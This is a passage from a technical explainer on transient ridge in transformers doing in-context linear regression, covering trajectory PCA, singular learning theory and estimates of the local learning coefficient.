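With one, two or four tasks, the model moves directly to dMMSE, and its new-task loss is lowest within the first 40 steps, before it has learned much. With six or eight tasks, the new-task loss falls part of the way towards ridge's before rising. Transient ridge is clear from 16 to 128 tasks, where the new-task loss falls towards ridge's and then climbs to dMMSE's. With 182 or 256 tasks, it climbs only part of the way to dMMSE's. The training loss of these two models was still falling very slowly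 at the last step, so their new-task loss might have changed with more training. From 362 tasks upwards, the models approach ridge and stay close to it.

Every model has a critical time, including those that never move far from ridge. The model with 362 tasks reaches its lowest new-task loss at step 28,300, less than a fifth of the way through training, but still ends close to ridge. An early minimum is therefore evidence of transience only if the loss rises substantially afterwards.

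Too little exposure to the training tasks does not explain why the models approach ridge. By step 2,570, the model with 16 tasks has trained on about 164,000 sequences from each task. The model with 128 tasks has trained on about 118,000 sequences per task by its own critical time. Both models could in principle have learned the task vectors from far less data.

For the models with clear transience, the critical time always falls in the first tenth of training, while the learning rate is still rising. The rate is about 5% of its final value at step 2,570 and about 29% at step 14,700. Equal numbers of steps therefore don't represent equal amounts of learning, and the exact critical times probably depend on this schedule. The pattern itself doesn't seem to require a rising learning rate, since Panwar and colleagues also found forgetting at a constant one.

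Critical time grows with $M$ over this range, barely changing between 32 and 46 tasks and then almost tripling between 46 and 64. Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller two-layer architectures, with widths of 128 or 256. All three showed transient ridge, and critical time again increased with $M$.

### Two thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred

In these runs, the final models change from dMMSE to ridge between 128 and 362 tasks. The threshold is about a hundred times higher for the base model of Raventós and colleagues.

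Much of the difference arises because Carroll and colleagues compared final models after a single length of training, rather than the effect of more data. Judged by a single run, the base model also changes at a much lower $M$. Its loss departs from dMMSE's above 64 tasks, and Panwar and colleagues' runs with the same architecture end close to ridge at 4,096 tasks or more. By this measure, the two-layer model stays close to dMMSE up to a slightly larger $M$ than the eight-layer model does, and reaches ridge at about a tenth as many tasks.

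The remaining difference could have several causes. The models of Carroll and colleagues have two layers instead of eight, and Raventós and colleagues found that their small model had a lower threshold when it had fewer layers. The number of weights is an unlikely cause, because the two-layer model has more weights than the base model. The noise variance is also half as large, and the learning rate stays at its maximum, whereas the base model's falls in the second half of the run. Because the two sets of runs differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters. Carroll and colleagues caution that the different architecture makes some of their results not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

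Their runs also leave open whether a model with, say, 512 tasks would leave ridge if it trained for much longer.

### The path on a task from the training set

To find out whether the detour through ridge also affects predictions on training tasks, Carroll and colleagues used the root task, which is in every finite training set. They compared the models using joint trajectory principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of predictions to a few coordinates and places all the models on the same axes.

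1. Take the 512 test sequences from the root task and run a checkpoint on them. With 16 predictions per sequence, this gives 8,192 numbers, which form one row of a matrix.
2. Add a row for every checkpoint of every model. With 24 models and 2,203 checkpoints each, the matrix has about 53,000 rows. Each column contains the predictions for one position in one sequence.
3. Subtract the average row from every row, so that only the differences between checkpoints remain.
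4. Find the direction in the 8,192-dimensional space along which the rows vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
5. Compute each checkpoint's coordinates along these directions, and join the checkpoints of each model in the order of training.

Write $f_M(t)$ for the row from the model with $M$ tasks at step $t$, $\bar{f}$ for the average row, and $v_i$ for the unit vector along component $i$. The coordinates are then

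$$\gamma_M^{\,i}(t) = \bigl(f_M(t) - \bar{f}\bigr)\cdot v_i.$$

Plotting $\gamma_M^{\,1}$ against $\gamma_M^{\,2}$ gives one curve per model. The analysis is joint because the directions $v_i$ are computed from all the models together, so the curves share axes and show whether two models passed through the same point. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so two checkpoints with different weights but equal predictions land on the same point. The predictions of ridge and dMMSE on the same 512 sequences can be plotted as reference points.

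The first component closely follows the loss on the root task. Since that loss falls during training, Carroll and colleagues interpret the component as a kind of development time, which advances quickly when a model is changing and slowly when it is not. The second follows the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and also correlates with the new-task loss.

On these axes, models trained on very few tasks move directly to dMMSE. As $M$ increases, the curves bend further towards ridge, until the models pass close to it before turning to dMMSE. Models trained on more than 256 tasks move to ridge and stop there. The curves are based on predictions for a task included in every finite training set. At intermediate $M$, a model therefore first predicts roughly as ridge would even on a task from its training set, and only later uses information specific to that task.

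The second component depends most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, which a model makes with two to four example pairs in the context. These are among the early positions where ridge and dMMSE differ most. Later predictions contribute mainly to the fourth component. In a plot of the second component against the fourth, the trajectory of the model trained on 128 tasks turns especially sharply.

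The two main components explain only 27.5% of the variance, so the plot leaves out most of the variation among checkpoints, and two models that meet in it could still differ in other ways. The curves also depend on the choice of checkpoints. The main analysis combines evenly spaced checkpoints with others whose spacing grows during training. Using only the latter gives similar curves, but using only the evenly spaced ones gives rather different curves, probably because few of those come from the early period in which the curves turn. The number of test sequences matters much less, and 16 give roughly the same curves as 512.

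### Random walks also turn

A curve that goes out, turns and comes back is what principal component analysis tends to produce from any long series of gradual changes, including random ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case of a random walk, in which every step is independent of the others and has no preferred direction. When the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component $i$ explains a share $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ of the variance. That is about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the coordinate along component $i$ is proportional to

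$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi i t}{n}\right).$$

The first coordinate therefore moves steadily from one end of its range to the other. The second crosses its range and returns, turning halfway through the walk. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. This shape comes entirely from the method, although it makes the walk look as if it headed towards a destination and then turned back. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the results matched these formulas very closely. They also analysed the weights of two image classifiers during training and found that the variance was distributed across the components much as in a random walk with a steady drift.

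Carroll and colleagues cite the random-walk result themselves and say that a turning point in such a plot is not necessarily meaningful and needs support from an independent measurement. They use the new-task loss, which reaches its minimum at the step where the second component turns. This is a good check because they compute that loss on different sequences and without principal component analysis. The timing of the turns is also evidence against an artefact, since a single random walk turns halfway through its list of checkpoints, whereas the transformers share a checkpoint schedule but turn at different steps depending on $M$.

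## The Bayesian account: a changing tradeoff between loss and learning coefficient

An explanation of transient ridge has to account for why a model approaches ridge and why it then leaves. dMMSE's lower training loss explains why the model ends up at that solution, but not why it approaches ridge first. The bias towards simplicity that Panwar and colleagues suggested explains the approach, but on its own it would keep the model at ridge.

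Carroll and colleagues combine the two ideas by proposing that accuracy and simplicity both matter throughout training, but accuracy counts for more as training goes on, so the simpler predictor has the advantage early and the more accurate one later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also trades loss against complexity, but models behaviour as a weighted mix of the two predictors.

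Testing the proposal requires a measure of simplicity and a rule for how its importance changes. Carroll and colleagues take both from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions.

### Why counting parameters misstates complexity

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This works well for a straight line with a slope and an intercept, because changing either number changes the line. In a neural network, many changes to the weights have no effect on the output. For example, some hidden units pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If we double all the weights into such a unit and halve all the weights out of it, the network computes the same function. If the weights out of the unit are zero, the weights into it can take any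 value. Attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices together, so scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged.

A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters changes the predictions to first order. Otherwise it is singular. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular. Their best weights typically form a connected set of constant loss. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) adds that the loss has zero curvature in some directions at such weights, so it is not shaped like the bowl that classical statistics assumes.

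The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much information a trained network contains. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point to pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, and distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. Results on both suggest that information and parameter count are only loosely connected. Standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, penalize each parameter equally. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) notes that statisticians can't apply these criteria directly to singular models.

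For transient ridge, counting parameters can't distinguish ridge from dMMSE, because both are settings of the same network's weights. A useful measure has to describe a particular solution within the network.

### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, does this by measuring how precisely the weights must be set. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $L$, and consider a small ball of weights around it. Write $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. This volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ falls, and for small $\epsilon$ it follows a power law,

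$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC at $w^*$. In some cases the formula also has a factor that is a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which changes too slowly to affect the exponent.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two loss functions of two parameters. The first is regular:

$$L = w_1^2 + w_2^2.$$

The parameters with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The other loss function is degenerate:

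$$L = w_1^2\, w_2^4.$$

This loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along both axes. Within the square where both parameters lie between $-1$ and $1$, its area is $8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}$. For small $\epsilon$ the first term dominates, which gives $\lambda = 1/4$.

| Permitted excess loss $\epsilon$ | Area for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Area for $w_1^2 w_2^4$ |
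|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 2.13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.76 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.25 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000000031 | 0.08 |

Each time the permitted loss falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by the same factor and the cross by a factor of about 3. In the last row, the cross still covers 2% of the square.

At a regular minimum with $d$ parameters, the LLC $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ serves as an effective number of parameters. The disc has two effective parameters, and the cross has half of one. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. For example, the loss $w_1^2$ doesn't depend on $w_2$, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$.

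The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of bits. Singling out a region of volume $V$ takes about $-\log_2 V$ bits. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so singling out the region takes $\lambda$ more bits. The weights of a solution with a high LLC therefore need many extra bits for each further gain in precision.

The constant $c$ depends on the scale of the parameters, but the exponent doesn't. If we replace $w_1^2$ with $100\,w_1^2$ in the regular example, the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but $\lambda$ stays at 1. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Measures of complexity based on curvature, however, can change when we rescale the weights of a hidden unit, even though the network still computes the same function.

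### Complexity for a particular network

It may seem obvious that dMMSE with 100 stored tasks is more complex than ridge, whose formula fits on one line. But the LLC doesn't measure the length of a formula. It measures how tightly a particular architecture's weights must be set to compute a function, and the two can disagree. Lau and colleagues give an example with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

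$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has a much longer description. Yet its LLC in this model is only $1/16$, while that of the identity function is $1/2$. The model computes the lookup table at $w = 0$, and because $w^8$ is tiny for small $w$, the parameter can move well away from zero with almost no effect. Near $w = 1$, where the model computes the identity function, $w^8$ changes quickly.

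Lau and colleagues call this example contrived because the weights of a real network define an algorithm rather than just blend two ready-made functions. But the example still shows that we can't tell from the formulas for ridge and dMMSE which has the higher LLC in a transformer. Storing more task vectors plausibly constrains more weights, but only a measurement can confirm this.

*Dead Directions* (2026) explains that calculating the learning coefficient exactly requires a change of coordinates that mathematicians have proved to exist but can't compute in practice for typical networks. Kurumadani notes that exact values are known only for some special networks, and derives upper bounds for three-layer networks. For transformers, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by sampling weights near a trained solution.

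### From volume to posterior probability

Singular learning theory connects the LLC to Bayesian inference about a network's weights. This inference uses a posterior over all possible weights, given $n$ training examples, whereas ridge and dMMSE use a posterior over tasks, given the pairs in one context.

Let $\varphi(w)$ be the prior density of the weights, and let $L_n(w)$ be the average negative log likelihood of the examples, a loss that is low when the network assigns high probability to the observed outputs. The posterior density is then proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. The posterior probability of a region $U$ of weights is proportional to

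$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The negative logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. A region with lower free energy has higher posterior probability.

A rough argument shows how the LLC enters. Let $u$ be the lowest-loss point in $U$. The exponential is close to its maximum, $e^{-nL(u)}$, for weights whose excess loss is below about $1/n$, and it soon becomes negligible as the excess loss rises further. The integral is therefore roughly the maximum multiplied by the volume of weights with excess loss below $1/n$:

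$$Z_n(U) \approx e^{-nL(u)} \times V(1/n) \propto e^{-nL(u)}\, n^{-\lambda(u)}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula,

$$F_n(U) \approx n L(u) + \lambda(u)\log n.$$

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula, in which the remaining terms grow no faster than $\log\log n$. The proof assumes that no equally good point in the region is more degenerate than $u$, and that the model and the prior meet some technical conditions. In a regular model, the complexity term is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

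The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with $\log n$. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore have lower free energy despite its higher loss, but as $n$ grows, any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity. This shift from a simpler solution to a lower-loss one within the same model is called internal model selection.

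### The crossing point

Suppose that the weights $u$ approximately compute ridge and the weights $v$ approximately compute dMMSE, each with its own surrounding region, $U$ and $V$. Write the gaps between them as

$$\Delta L = L(u) - L(v), \qquad \Delta\lambda = \lambda(v) - \lambda(u).$$

Both gaps are positive if ridge is less accurate and simpler. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the odds:

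$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} = F_n(V) - F_n(U) \approx \Delta\lambda \log n - n\,\Delta L.$$

This is positive as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

Since $n/\log n$ increases with $n$ for $n > 3$, the ridge region is more probable up to some number of examples, after which the dMMSE region is more probable.

In an invented example, the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 20, so the ratio of the LLC gap to the loss gap is 2,000.

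| Examples $n$ | Loss term $n\,\Delta L$ | Complexity term $\Delta\lambda\log n$ | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Ridge |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Ridge |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Equal |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | dMMSE |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | dMMSE |

The dMMSE region becomes more probable than the ridge region near $n = 19{,}800$. The change is abrupt because the terms in the table are logarithms of probabilities. The ridge region is more than 1,000 times as probable as the dMMSE region at 19,000 examples, but less than one-thousandth as probable at 20,600.

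Another invented pair has a loss gap of 0.001 and an LLC gap of 40. The ratio is 40,000, and the crossing comes near $n = 527{,}000$, about 27 times later. A smaller loss gap and a larger LLC gap both delay the crossing.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked a crossing of this kind in a real posterior. Their network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them, and it is small enough to compare the formula directly with samples from the posterior. Each of the six inputs has a two-dimensional weight vector, and in the solutions that dominate the posterior these vectors form regular polygons. The pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher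 because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, each of which adds 0.5.

The crossing predicted from the loss and LLC gaps alone is at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, which gives a lower density to the hexagon's larger weights, and this moved the predicted crossing to 601. In their samples, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula therefore works in this case, but leaving out the smaller terms would have made the prediction about a quarter too early. Carroll and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between ridge and dMMSE. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, which matters most when $n$ is small.

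### Squared error and log likelihood

The theory uses negative log likelihood, whereas the transformers minimize squared error. The two losses differ only in scale if we treat the network's prediction as the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$. The negative log likelihood of one output is then

$$\frac{(\hat{y}_k - y_k)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

The second term is the same for every predictor, so it cancels when we compare two solutions. The factor $1/(2s^2)$ multiplies the loss gap but doesn't affect the LLC, because multiplying the loss by a constant only rescales $\epsilon$, which changes $c$ but not the exponent.

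The rescaling does move the crossing. With $s^2$ equal to the noise variance of 0.125, the factor is 4 for each prediction. A sequence contains sixteen predictions, so a gap in average squared error becomes a gap 64 times as large in the log likelihood of a sequence. If the invented loss gap of 0.01 were in squared error, the crossing would come after about 160 sequences, too few to trust a formula that holds for large $n$. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions about which solution comes first and how this depends on $M$, not to calculate the training step at which a model leaves ridge.

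### From the posterior to gradient training

Watanabe's formula describes a probability distribution over weights, whereas a transformer in training has just one setting of its weights at a time, which gradient steps change. Carroll and colleagues use the amount of training in place of $n$. The analogy is natural in their experiment because every step uses new sequences, so the total amount of data grows steadily. But nobody has proved that training follows the posterior, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the correspondence as a hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues suppose that training obeys some similar principle, not yet known, that mainly involves the loss and the LLC.

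One reason to expect such a principle is that many networks move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Researchers have studied this progression in detail in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, and in a few other models. Each study uses its own notion of complexity, while the LLC applies to any network. Another reason is a general result about dynamical systems, that the geometry around the flat points of a landscape influences the paths through it. The LLC describes that geometry, so it could plausibly affect gradient training as well.

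Chen and colleagues looked for the progression in their small network by training it with gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The level periods corresponded to polygon solutions from the same family that dominates the posterior, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. For all but two of the transitions they observed, their analysis suggests that the posterior would move between the same two solutions as $n$ grows, and it was inconclusive for the other two.

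However, Chen and colleagues never saw the move from pentagon to hexagon in training, though they had confirmed it in the posterior. They point out that the posterior can shift between distant regions, while gradient descent has to travel through the weights in between and may meet a barrier of high loss. For transient ridge, the theory can therefore predict that dMMSE eventually has the lower free energy, but not that training can reach the dMMSE solution.

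Wang and Murfet tested the influence of the LLC by intervening on it. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula ranks them by LLC alone, so the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each rule, then changed the mix of examples to raise one rule's LLC relative to the other's. After retraining, the share of models that followed each rule shifted in the predicted direction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but changing the training examples also changes the gradients directly, so the LLC may not be the only cause.

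The formula applies to a local minimum of the loss, and it is also uncertain whether ridge is one. If the ridge weights are a local minimum when $M$ is finite, a model near them can leave only through the randomness of its batches or by taking steps large enough to jump out. If they are not a minimum, the model can move downhill, but the formula no longer strictly covers them. Carroll and colleagues consider it unclear whether the solutions that govern training are the ones where their models finally settle.

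This form of the account doesn't extend to grokking, where the later, general solution is simpler than the earlier one and has about the same loss. The general solution should therefore have had the advantage from the beginning, based on the two main terms of the free energy. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms could allow such a transition.

### Three ranges of task diversity

To apply the formula to transient ridge, we need to know how the gaps in loss and LLC change with $M$. The loss gap shrinks as $M$ grows because dMMSE converges to ridge. Carroll and colleagues expect the LLC of the dMMSE solution to grow, since it has to encode more tasks. The LLC of the ridge solution should stay about the same because ridge doesn't depend on the training tasks. These trends divide the values of $M$ into three ranges.

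| Task diversity $M$ | Loss of dMMSE compared with ridge | LLC of dMMSE compared with ridge | Expected path in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Much lower | Directly to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | To ridge, then to dMMSE |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, staying there until training ends |

When task diversity is lowest, with one training task, dMMSE is a fixed linear function of the input. The network can ignore the context, which is much easier than solving a new regression problem for each sequence. With two or four tasks, it only has to identify which of a few fixed functions applies. dMMSE is simpler and more accurate than ridge in these cases, so ridge has no advantage at any point. This matches the direct path to dMMSE that Carroll and colleagues' models took with so few tasks.

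**Intermediate diversity.** Once there are enough tasks, storing and comparing them requires more precise weights than computing ridge. Ridge has the lower free energy early in training, but dMMSE does later. As $M$ grows within this range, the loss gap shrinks and the LLC gap widens, as they do between the first and second invented pairs of gaps. Models trained on more tasks should therefore start moving from ridge toward dMMSE later. The observed critical times increase with $M$, which is consistent with this prediction.

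With thousands of tasks, dMMSE is barely more accurate than ridge but probably much more complex. The point where the tradeoff starts to favor dMMSE then lies beyond the end of training, so the model stays close to ridge. Taken literally, the formula implies that every model with a finite $M$ would eventually move away from ridge, which is hard to reconcile with the task-diversity threshold.

Between these ranges, neither solution has much advantage over the other, so Carroll and colleagues expect the paths to change gradually with $M$. The partial detours of the models with six and eight tasks fit this expectation.

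The agreement with the observed paths is encouraging, but it is limited as a test. Panwar and colleagues had already described the main pattern, so the explanation had to fit it from the start. Its claims about complexity are riskier, because nothing in the earlier results required the LLC to behave in any particular way. The account makes these predictions about quantities that researchers can compute or estimate:

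- The loss gap between ridge and dMMSE on the training tasks shrinks as $M$ grows. This follows from the formulas for the two predictors and doesn't depend on the theory.
- Among models that end close to dMMSE, those trained on more tasks have a higher LLC.
- At very low $M$, the LLC of these models is below that of models that end close to ridge. It rises above that level at roughly the value of $M$ where transient ridge begins, between about 6 and 16 tasks in the runs of Carroll and colleagues.
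- Models that end close to ridge all have about the same LLC, whatever their $M$.
- Within a single run at intermediate $M$, the LLC rises as the model leaves ridge for dMMSE.

The third prediction is the most specific. If dMMSE had a higher LLC than ridge even with one or two tasks, the theory would predict that these models approach ridge before moving to dMMSE, which they do not. If dMMSE still had a lower LLC than ridge at 64 or 128 tasks, the loss and LLC would both favour dMMSE throughout training, and the two main terms of the free energy could not explain why those models approach ridge.

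## What the learning-coefficient measurements show

Carroll and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by estimating the LLC of their trained transformers. The estimates fit the account well for small task sets, but the evidence is weaker for larger numbers of tasks $M$. For models that stay close to ridge, the LLC of the competing dMMSE solution remains unknown.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

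Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If the weights can change in many directions without raising the loss much, the LLC is low.

The rise in loss gives the LLC only if the perturbed weights come from the right distribution. Near the trained weights $w^*$, the estimator samples weights $w$ with a density proportional to

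$$e^{-n\beta\,\left(L(w)-L(w^*)\right)}.$$

The number $n\beta$ acts as an effective sample size. The larger it is, the more the draws concentrate on weights with low loss.

To see why this works, write $\epsilon$ for the excess loss of a draw. The volume of weights with excess loss below $\epsilon$ is about $c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$, so the volume in a thin layer at that level is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Among the draws, $\epsilon$ therefore has a density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the average rise in loss by $n\beta$ recovers the LLC:

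$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

For the disc-shaped example $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, sampling at $n\beta = 30$ gives an average rise in loss of 1/30, and so the correct LLC of 1. For the cross-shaped example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the same setting gives an LLC of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.25, because the power law is accurate only at very low loss. Raising $n\beta$ to 3,000 brings the estimate to 0.23.

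Nobody can draw directly from this distribution for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient training with added noise. A chain of steps starts at $w^*$, and each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Bigr] + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\nabla L_m(w)$ is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples, and the noise for each weight is Gaussian with variance $\eta$. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss while the noise spreads them out. The term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards $w^*$, so that the chain doesn't move to a different solution.

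Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps from each set of trained weights. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain, to give the weights time to spread out, and kept the other 1,500, so each estimate is an average over 12,000 draws. They used batches of 1,024 sequences, a step size $\eta$ of 0.00005, a pull $\gamma$ of 0.01 and an effective sample size of 30.

To choose these settings, they tried a grid of values on a few runs and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly depended on the step size. Within that range, they made the effective sample size as large as they could. The theoretically recommended value is $n/\log n$, which equals 30 for a data set of only about 150 sequences. The pull toward the trained solution is also very weak. Over 4,000 steps, the noise alone moves a weight that has no effect on the loss by about 0.45, and the pull barely reduces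 this. The chains stay near the trained solution more because they are short than because of the pull.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates closely matched the known values in networks of up to 100 million weights, even when estimation started from weights found by gradient training. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull towards $w^*$ leaves the coefficient unchanged. For networks whose true LLC is unknown, they recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than relying on the absolute values.

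### The LLC at the end of training

Carroll and colleagues first checked the loss. The gap between ridge's and dMMSE's loss on the training tasks shrinks as $M$ grows, as follows from the formulas for the two predictors. The transformers' loss is close to dMMSE's below the task-diversity threshold and close to ridge's above it.

The LLC estimates were a more serious test of the account because they could have contradicted it. For models trained on many tasks, the LLC converges to that of the model trained on unlimited tasks, which Carroll and colleagues take as the LLC of the ridge solution. For models that end close to dMMSE, the LLC is below this value at small $M$ and rises with $M$, crossing the ridge value at about the number of tasks where transient ridge begins.

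This crossing is the best evidence for the account from the regression experiments. Without it, the account could not explain why only models trained on more than a few tasks approach ridge first. Carroll and colleagues found the same general pattern in three smaller two-layer architectures, so the pattern doesn't depend on one network size.

Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the models near dMMSE levels off. This surprised Carroll and colleagues, who had expected it to keep rising because the model needs to store more tasks. They suggest that the transformers may only partly approximate dMMSE at these values of $M$. Storing rough versions of 128 tasks might require no more precision than storing 32 tasks well.

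The sampling could also contribute to the levelling-off. At an effective sample size of 30, an LLC estimate of 3 would mean an average excess loss of 0.1 across the sampled weights, close to the noise variance of 0.125. Once dMMSE's advantage over ridge is smaller than the excess loss of a typical draw, the estimate may no longer reflect the precision that dMMSE requires. Estimates at larger effective sample sizes could test this, if the chains remained stable.

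The account is consistent with a constant LLC between 32 and 128 tasks, because a shrinking loss gap is enough to delay the move from ridge to dMMSE. But the loss gap alone would then have to explain the delay in this range, and the idea that more tasks make dMMSE more complex has direct support only up to 32 tasks.

### Limits of the end-of-training estimates

The LLC is a property of a particular network's weights, so ridge and dMMSE have no LLC of their own. Carroll and colleagues can only measure the LLC of a transformer that behaves like one of these predictors and assume that it is the relevant one. Their evidence that the transformers behave this way comes mainly from sequences built from training tasks, and they acknowledge that the match may not hold for every input.

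This creates a gap in the evidence at high $M$. According to the account, models stay close to ridge there because dMMSE has become much more complex for only a slight gain in accuracy. Checking this would require the LLC of a transformer that implements dMMSE for, say, 1,000 tasks, but none of the runs with that many tasks ended near dMMSE. Extrapolating from smaller task sets doesn't help much either, because the estimates level off.

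The LLC for ridge at low $M$ has a similar problem. The account compares two solutions under the same loss, so testing it with a training set of 64 tasks requires the LLC of the ridge weights on sequences from those 64 tasks. The reference value instead comes from a model trained on unlimited tasks. Since the LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, the two values could differ. The models trained on thousands of tasks do agree with the reference value, but their training data are much closer to the unlimited case.

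Some of the chains had not settled. For 25 checkpoints from different runs, Carroll and colleagues compared the average over the first tenth of the retained draws with the average over the last half. The difference was below 1% for 16 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were checkpoints whose loss was also visibly drifting, mainly the final ones of runs with few tasks. A stricter statistical test rejected most of the chains, but they set it aside because it is sensitive to tiny trends when the draws lie close together.

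The unsettled chains matter because they come from the models with few tasks, which are at the low end of the crossing. A chain starts at trained weights with low loss and then spreads out, so stopping it too early would normally make the LLC estimate too low. A drift of a few percent is unlikely to reverse the order of the LLC estimates for one task and unlimited tasks, but it could shift the value of $M$ at which the LLC crosses the ridge value.

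### The LLC during training

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run, because comparing final models doesn't show whether it rises when a single model shifts from ridge to dMMSE. The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint may not be at one. The estimates at these checkpoints are still stable, but their meaning is less certain.

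For some of the smaller task sets that show transient ridge, the LLC spikes at around the critical time, as the account predicts if the model is moving from a simple solution to a more complex one. For larger task sets in the transient range, the spike as the models leave ridge is weaker or absent, although these models still end with a higher LLC than the model trained on unlimited tasks.

One reason may be that the LLC falls late in training in every run, including the one with unlimited tasks. For the larger task sets, the critical time comes near or during this fall, so the fall could hide a rise.

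Carroll and colleagues interpret the fall using *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which followed a smaller two-layer transformer trained on unlimited tasks. That model first learned to predict roughly zero for every input, then began to use the context, and its LLC rose sharply. Later the LLC fell while the model's predictions on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. During this period, many weights in some parts of the network collapsed to zero, and the model got worse at tasks with extremely large entries, which almost never occur in training.

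If the same process explains the fall in the runs of Carroll and colleagues, the fall has little to do with the choice between ridge and dMMSE, since the process also occurs when there is no finite task set to memorize. The fall still affects the end-of-training comparison, because two final models can differ in LLC either because they use different predictors or because their weights have collapsed to different degrees, and the estimates don't separate these causes.

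The theory also has trouble explaining the fall. As with grokking, the two main terms of the free energy don't explain a late move to a simpler solution with nearly the same loss. Smaller terms might explain it, but nobody has measured them in these models.

Carroll and colleagues also consider the possibility that training selects between early, unfinished forms of ridge and dMMSE, and that later changes produce the final weights. The spikes fit this version of the account because they appear around the critical time. If so, the LLCs measured at the end of training are those of the wrong solutions. However, there is no obvious way to find the early solutions and measure them separately.

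### Whether gradient training follows the posterior

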